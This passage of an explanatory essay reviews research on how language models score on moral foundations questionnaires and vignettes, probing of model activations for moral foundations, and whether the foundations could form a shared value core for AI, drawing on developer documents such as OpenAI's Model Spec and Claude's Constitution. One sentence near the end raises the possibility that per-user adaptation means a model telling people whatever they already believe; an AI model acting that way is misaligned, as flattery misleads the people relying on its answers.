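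Their figures also suggest that the leniency is mostly toward violations of loyalty and authority. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated purity violations 2.36 on average and care violations 2.31. Mistral rated purity violations almost exactly as harshly as unfairness. Such harsh ratings of sexual or bodily transgressions don't fit the usual picture of an American liberal.

### Why the results reversed

The differences most likely come from the models themselves. Developers now train chatbots extensively on human feedback, and the people who write the guidelines and rate the answers tend to reward avoiding harm and unfairness. Kirgis found that models from the same company gave similar ratings, which fits this explanation, but he says he cannot tell from his data which stage of training produced the differences.

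The two studies also measured different things. Abdulhai and colleagues asked about abstract principles and looked for the nearest political group, while Kirgis asked about concrete acts and measured the difference from one national average. A model with similar questionnaire scores across the foundations could look conservative by the first method and still be lenient about disloyal acts in the second. Some vignettes, such as one in which an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, may also pit loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly. Separating these explanations would require giving both instruments to old and new models and scoring them all the same way.

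Whether a model looks biased also depends on which people it is compared with. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses 1,282 Norwegians as its human reference. On a scale from 6 to 36, they scored 5 to 7 points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness. A model that appears to have a liberal bias by American standards may therefore be close to the Norwegian average.

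### Whether the scores measure values

People who score high on a foundation in the MFQ also tend to judge violations of it harshly in the vignettes. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same is true of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They ran each model up to 200 times, gave it both instruments in a single conversation each time, and treated each run as one participant.

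They conclude that both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which reaches 1 when all the items for a foundation agree perfectly. Psychologists usually want at least .7. GPT-4 averaged .81 on the MFQ and .72 on the vignettes. Claude averaged .91 on the vignettes but only .46 on the MFQ, so the conclusion overstates how consistent Claude's questionnaire answers were.

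The models' MFQ scores only weakly predicted their vignette ratings. MFQ scores explained 17% to 38% of the variation in people's ratings, but at most about 10%, and usually less than 8%, in the models' ratings. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of every kind of violation, including unfairness and cruelty. Nunes and colleagues call the mismatch between scores and ratings hypocrisy, because the models endorse a value in the abstract and then don't apply it.

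Their method doesn't quite support that charge. The correlation exists in people because different people have different values. Repeated runs of one model differ mainly by chance, so there may be no variation in values to measure. A model that held the same values in every run and applied them perfectly would also show no correlation. A fairer test would compare many different models to see whether those with higher purity scores on the MFQ also judge purity violations more harshly.

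The result does not provide the kind of evidence for models that justifies using the questionnaires on people. Measurement invariance is hard to establish even between two countries, so researchers should not assume it holds between people and models.

When a test is repeated, the stability of a model's answers depends on the foundation. Oliver and colleagues gave each model the same vignettes five times within five hours. Ratings of purity violations were very stable, while those for loyalty and authority were the least stable. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on loyalty, the agreement between runs was .05, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. So the largest gap that Kirgis found is on a foundation where some models' answers are close to random.

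In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Sarah Schröder and colleagues made small changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People's ratings shifted accordingly, while the models' ratings changed much less. This suggests that when models agree with people about well-known scenarios, they may partly be responding to familiar wording.

### Other languages, countries and personas

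If models had learned each culture's moral outlook from its texts, their answers should change with the language of the question as people's do. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral) 100 times in each of eight languages. Aksoy then compared their answers with those of 100 people in each of six languages.

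The scores changed with the language, so the models were not simply translating one English morality. But the changes were often the opposite of those found among people. People's purity scores rise with cultural distance from the United States, yet all four models scored higher on purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. This grouping of languages is crude, since it counts Russian as WEIRD and treats Spanish as one culture. But in the direct comparison with people, the models were also closest to human answers and to each other in English, and deviated most in Arabic and Japanese.

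Simon Münker reached a similar conclusion in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared several models' questionnaire answers with those of people from 19 cultural settings. The models understated the differences between cultures, and larger models were not reliably better at reproducing them.

Researchers also need reliable human data to compare models with people in many countries. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses both the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The researchers had three AI models sort the poll's questions by foundation, then checked the resulting country scores against the MFQ-2 in 15 countries. The country rankings from the two surveys were very similar on purity, loyalty and authority. On the other foundations, the rankings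 agreed weakly or even disagreed, so the researchers dropped those foundations.

The agreement on purity suggests that the national differences in people's MFQ-2 scores are real, even though purity failed its invariance test. For care and fairness, whether a model matches a country may depend on which survey researchers choose.

Other tests assign the model a political identity in the prompt. Gabriel Simmons found that models change their moral justifications to fit that identity, a tendency he called moral mimicry. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, cites this finding as part of its argument that moral test scores do not imply stable moral beliefs.

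Personas can also reintroduce the bias they are meant to remove. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) combined answers to World Values Survey questions into 93,312 cultural profiles and had models write characters to match. Most of the characters were from North America and Europe, and the United States was the most common country.

### Looking inside the models

Models may distinguish the foundations internally even if their answers are unreliable. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell two kinds of text apart. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

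Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a method that needs no training to find a direction in a model's activations for each foundation. They averaged the activations over about 200 short scenarios for that foundation, then subtracted the average for other scenarios. They did this for 14 models, seven trained only to predict text and seven versions trained further to follow instructions.

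The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. All five foundations were detectable in all seven text-prediction models, so the models pick up the distinctions before anyone trains them to behave well. But the separation was modest. In the typical model, a post about authority scored higher than a comparison post 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even these figures come from whichever layer worked best.

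The directions affect how models answer. Yu and colleagues found that, in 68 of 70 cases, the more of a foundation's direction they added to a model's activations, the higher the model scored on that foundation in the MFQ-2. Pushing a model toward the binding foundations also made it describe itself as more conservative, which is consistent with the American survey data.

The foundations did not form the two groups that the theory describes. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, but purity was distinct from both in 12. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care.

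In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes for six moral foundations, including liberty, on three small open models. Each probe learned from only 32 pairs of sentences, each pairing a moral sentence with a neutral one on the same topic. Reblitz-Richardson compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The moral probes averaged about .26, while six probes for non-moral features, such as tense and topic, averaged .013. The moral directions are therefore distinct but related, though what they share could be emotional language rather than morality.

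This study found no individualizing-binding split either, but it could not have ruled one out. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. The theory's division would fit best by chance one time in ten, so even that result would not have met the usual standard of one in twenty. The division never ranked above fourth in the main model. Care and purity were the most consistent pair, perhaps because both involve protecting something vulnerable.

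A successful probe is limited evidence that a model organizes morality by the foundations. The probes for tense and topic also worked perfectly at their best layer, so a probe can find almost any distinction that shows up in wording. When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm group the moral sentences without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. Neither paper tested a rival list, such as Curry and colleagues' seven kinds of cooperation, which might have worked equally well.

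### Why this is weak evidence about human nature

Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions support moral pluralism over Gray's harm-based account. In their appendix, they write more cautiously that the results are not a direct test of human moral cognition. Gray's dispute with the pluralists is about mental mechanisms, and text alone can't settle it.

Inferring innateness from language models is even harder to justify. Models learn from what people write, and people would write much the same things about cruelty, betrayal and desecration whether their concern came from evolution or upbringing. The training text probably also includes articles about moral foundations theory, along with its questionnaires and vignettes. The animals in the monkey experiment had not yet learned to fear snakes, whereas language models have no comparable period without exposure to human morality.

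If anything, the probing results slightly support the theory's critics. At the start of the model's training, Reblitz-Richardson's probes did no better than guessing. After 5,000 training steps, they were right 97% of the time. The model had no evolved readiness for morality, so ordinary learning from language can produce distinctions like those between the foundations. But a model reads far more words than any child hears, so this doesn't show that children learn the distinctions in the same way.

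## Whether the foundations could supply a shared value core for AI

A developer who wants a model to behave acceptably in every country could look for a shared value core, meaning a set of values that people across cultures endorse and that is definite enough to guide what the model does. The argument for building one out of the moral foundations needs three premises:

1. People everywhere share the foundations.
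2. What they share is definite enough to settle cases.
3. What people share is what an AI should act on.

### How many foundations pass

A simple test of the first premise is to call a foundation shared if its average is above 3, the midpoint of the MFQ-2's five-point scale, in every country surveyed. Atari and colleagues published averages for 19 nations but did not run this test, so the counts below are new calculations from their averages.

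| Foundation | Nations above 3 | Nations above 3.5 | Nations where it is the single highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Proportionality | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| Authority | 18 | 16 | 3 |
| Loyalty | 18 | 15 | 2 |
| Purity | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Equality | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Only care and proportionality pass the cutoff in every country sampled. Loyalty and authority fail only in Japan, so leaving Japan out expands the core to four foundations. With Japan included and a cutoff of 3.5, no foundation passes. The size of the core therefore depends on the cutoff and the sample, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

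Even care averaged only just above the midpoint in Japan, at 3.03 among about 200 people, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1. Probably about half of them scored below the midpoint.

Japan had the lowest average of the 19 nations on every foundation except purity. These low scores may have more to do with how people there answer surveys than with what they value. Ranking the foundations within each country avoids this problem. By this method, care ranks first or second in 17 nations, including Belgium, where it ties with proportionality for first, and fourth in Mexico and Peru.

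But rankings depend on how easy each foundation's items are to agree with. A person can reject the equality item about equal incomes and still believe that courts should treat everyone equally. Equality's low ranking may therefore reflect opinions about income more than opinions about equal treatment.

The first premise therefore holds only in a weak form. Among people with the education and internet access to take such a survey, concern about suffering and the belief that rewards should match contributions are both common nearly everywhere.

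### A brother's fraud

Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that his brother claims disability benefits while working full time, and asks whether to report him. Loyalty counts against reporting, while fairness, in the sense of proportionality, counts in favor because the brother is taking money he isn't entitled to. Even if the man and everyone he knows care about both, the assistant can't determine from that which should take priority.

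The national averages would be poor weights for the assistant to use. In 8 of the 19 nations, the averages for loyalty and proportionality are within 0.06 of each other, a difference that could easily be sampling error. The gap is larger in France, where proportionality averages 4.12 and loyalty 3.86, but it would be absurd to advise every French user to report his brother because of it. The scores measure how strongly people agree with general statements, not how much money a brother's trust is worth or whether it matters that he has children to feed.

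People who share both values have long disagreed about such cases. In the *Analects*, a governor tells Confucius about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, upright fathers and sons cover for each other.

The foundations can still help the assistant write a better answer by drawing attention to the possibility that reporting a brother may feel like a betrayal. A reply that addressed only the fraud would miss this. But to recommend either course, the assistant needs a way to rank the two values in this case, and the theory doesn't provide one.

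People who write ethical principles for AI can also agree on a word but disagree about what it means. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness. He asks whether these words are "placeholders" that hide disagreement. For example, two people can both want AI to be fair when one means only that it should be free of harmful bias, and the other also cares about who gains and loses from it.

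### From what people value to what an AI should do

Even if the first two premises were true, the third would need its own defense, because a description of people's moral beliefs can't establish that anyone should act on them. People everywhere seem inclined to favor their own group over strangers, but few would call that a reason to build the same bias into a model.

In the last part of "The Righteous Mind", Haidt says he doesn't know which ethical theory is best for people's private lives. But for laws and public policies in diverse Western democracies, he sees "no compelling alternative to utilitarianism", the view that the best policy is the one that produces the greatest total good.

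Haidt thinks Jeremy Bentham, who founded modern utilitarianism, should have read the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Durkheim argued that people need to belong to groups with shared norms and suffer when those norms break down. Haidt therefore proposes a "Durkheimian" utilitarianism, which allows that the binding foundations may be crucial to a good society.

This doesn't support the third premise. Haidt would have lawmakers encourage loyalty if it helps people flourish, not just because most people value it. He also warns against anyone who thinks one configuration of the foundations suits all societies in all eras, so he would presumably reject a universal core built from the foundations.

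His argument is also about legislation, so it is unclear how far it applies to an AI assistant. Advice to one man about his brother is a private matter, but a model that gives millions of people the same advice can affect a society much as a law does.

### The dispute over the binding foundations

The hardest choice for anyone building a core is whether to include loyalty, authority and purity.

A shared core that left out loyalty and authority would not be neutral. Both average above the midpoint in 18 of the 19 nations, and authority is the highest of all six foundations in Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Suppose a woman in Lima feels morally obliged to obey her parents. A model that recognized only care and fairness would treat this duty as a custom or a personal preference. Such a model would apply the morality of secular Western liberals to everyone else. Kirgis measured leniency toward disloyalty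 and disobedience, which suggests that some models already lean that way. Gabriel warns that building a single moral doctrine into powerful technology could lead to domination.

The main argument against including loyalty, authority and purity is that people who value them also tend to defer to authority. In a study of 1,410 people, 82.1% of them American, Atari and colleagues compared MFQ-2 scores with scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. The scale measures deference to established authorities, support for traditional values, and aggression toward outsiders when authorities approve of it. One item states that women should have to promise to obey their husbands. Scores on the scale correlated at .61 with loyalty, .69 with authority and .73 with purity. A model that gave these foundations substantial weight might side with a husband or a government against the person asking it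 for help.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The authoritarianism scale asks about obedience and tradition, so it overlaps with authority and purity by design. The individualizing side has a similar problem, since equality correlated at .58 with left-wing authoritarianism. Equality also correlated at .42 with a preference for rewarding merit, which is odd because it is supposed to be distinct from proportionality. Some participants may have agreed with most statements, which would inflate many of these figures. The sample was also mostly American, so it provides little evidence about what respect for authority correlates with in Peru or Nigeria.

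The worry about deference doesn't depend on the correlations, though. Respecting rank always means deferring to particular people, so an assistant that serves both parents and their adult children would have to decide whose wishes come first.

As a compromise, an assistant could advise people about their own duties but refuse to help anyone enforce those duties on others. It could help the woman in Lima honor her parents, but not help her parents force her to obey. Many traditional people would correctly object that this puts individual choice above authority whenever the two conflict. It is still a better policy than ignoring the binding foundations, because it takes her sense of duty seriously without letting others use it to control her.

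### Agreement without a shared morality

Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for AI, given that people will go on disagreeing about morality. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks agree on principles for one area of life, each for their own reasons. Some support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and others because rights protect citizens from the state or reduce suffering. In moral foundations theory's terms, they may arrive at the same rule from different foundations. A developer seeking agreement should therefore look to rules for conduct, which people can accept without sharing a foundation.

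Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for an overlapping consensus on AI, but he sees a trade-off. Rights against violence and bodily interference have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions. Rights to goods such as health care and education would give an AI more guidance, but fewer people accept them. The foundations involve the same trade-off, since "care about suffering" is widely accepted partly because it leaves so much open. Gabriel concluded in 2020 that talk of such a consensus might be premature, partly because the published codes came mostly from economically developed countries.

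He also considers asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. He expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Google DeepMind (2023) found some experimental support for this last guess, reporting that participants who reasoned behind the veil were more likely to choose an AI that helped the most disadvantaged.

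Gabriel's last proposal is to combine people's views through a fair procedure, such as voting. Foundation scores could be an input to such a procedure. The fairness of the procedure would then justify the result, whether or not the foundations were universal.

### What a developer could do with the foundations

A developer could still write a fixed core and accept that it will be thin. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) draws on moral philosophy to propose five values based on what human existence requires: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. Because this list doesn't come from surveys, it avoids arguments about cutoffs and samples. It is no more help with the brother's case, in which truth conflicts with the family ties that a society also needs.

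Another option is to train a model to match the average of some population. Kirgis asks, without answering, whether this should be the goal, with the average updated to fit the politics and culture that a user specifies. But an average may describe nobody. In Atari and colleagues' 19-nation data, Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity and people with no religion averaged 2.45. In a country split evenly between two such groups, a model matching the average would score about 3.2, which is far from both. There is also a moral objection, since Gabriel points out that harmful or oppressive practices can have wide support within a society.

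Adapting to each user avoids the problem with averages, but the model then has to work out what the user values. It could rely on a caricature, as Abdulhai and colleagues suspected GPT-3 did with conservatism. Adaptation could also mean telling people whatever they already believe. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) limits this by not letting personalization or localization override its more important principles, except where the law requires it.

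The least ambitious use of the foundations is to audit models for bias. Researchers can compare a model's judgments with those of a chosen group of people and let others decide whether a difference is a fault. An audit doesn't depend on any of the three premises, but it does need a test that measures something stable in a model, and the loyalty vignettes in particular have not done that reliably.

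Developers can also audit values without the foundations. For *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 300,000 real conversations with its model Claude and summarized the values Claude expressed on four axes, including one from emotional warmth to rigor. This method measures how a model behaves with actual users, whereas the vignettes allow comparison with human ratings.

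For now, auditing is the most defensible use of the foundations, because a mistaken audit can be corrected before anyone changes the model.

### What developers have published

The values that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want in their models overlap only partly with the foundations. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) that it had reorganized its guidance around five values: care, honesty and transparency, harm minimization, support for human agency, and faithfulness to what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically similar to the old one.

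Of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, harm minimization is the closest to the care foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's "care" covers attention to the people affected, reliable work, and following relevant social and professional norms. Those norms could include local expectations about family or rank, but neither fairness nor any of the binding foundations is a core value in its own right.

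*Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of "correct" values. Anthropic hopes that many people "across ethical traditions" would recognize Claude as sensible and culturally savvy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). This standard resembles Gabriel's overlapping consensus, because people can approve of the same conduct for different reasons. It is less useful where traditions disagree about the conduct itself, as Confucius and the governor did.

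An assistant can sometimes avoid taking sides. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI wrote that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. This is reasonable when an assistant advises the man with the dishonest brother, since the decision is his. It doesn't help an AI agent that is processing a company's invoices and discovers that the owner's brother has been padding his, because the agent has to either flag those invoices or pay them.

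Both companies also make honesty central. It is one of OpenAI's five values, and it comes first in Anthropic's description of being "broadly ethical", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports. In moral foundations theory, however, honesty is only a candidate foundation.

The difference makes sense because the theory is meant to explain human moral judgments, while developers choose traits for a system that people rely on for information. People have reason to want truthful answers however much or little they care about purity. Honesty may therefore be a better candidate for a shared value core than most of the foundations, whether or not it is innate.

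Honesty would still be only part of a core. OpenAI defines it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and an assistant could meet that standard perfectly without knowing whether to recommend reporting the brother. Honesty can also conflict with other values. Anthropic cites balancing it with compassion as an example of the difficult trade-offs Claude will face.
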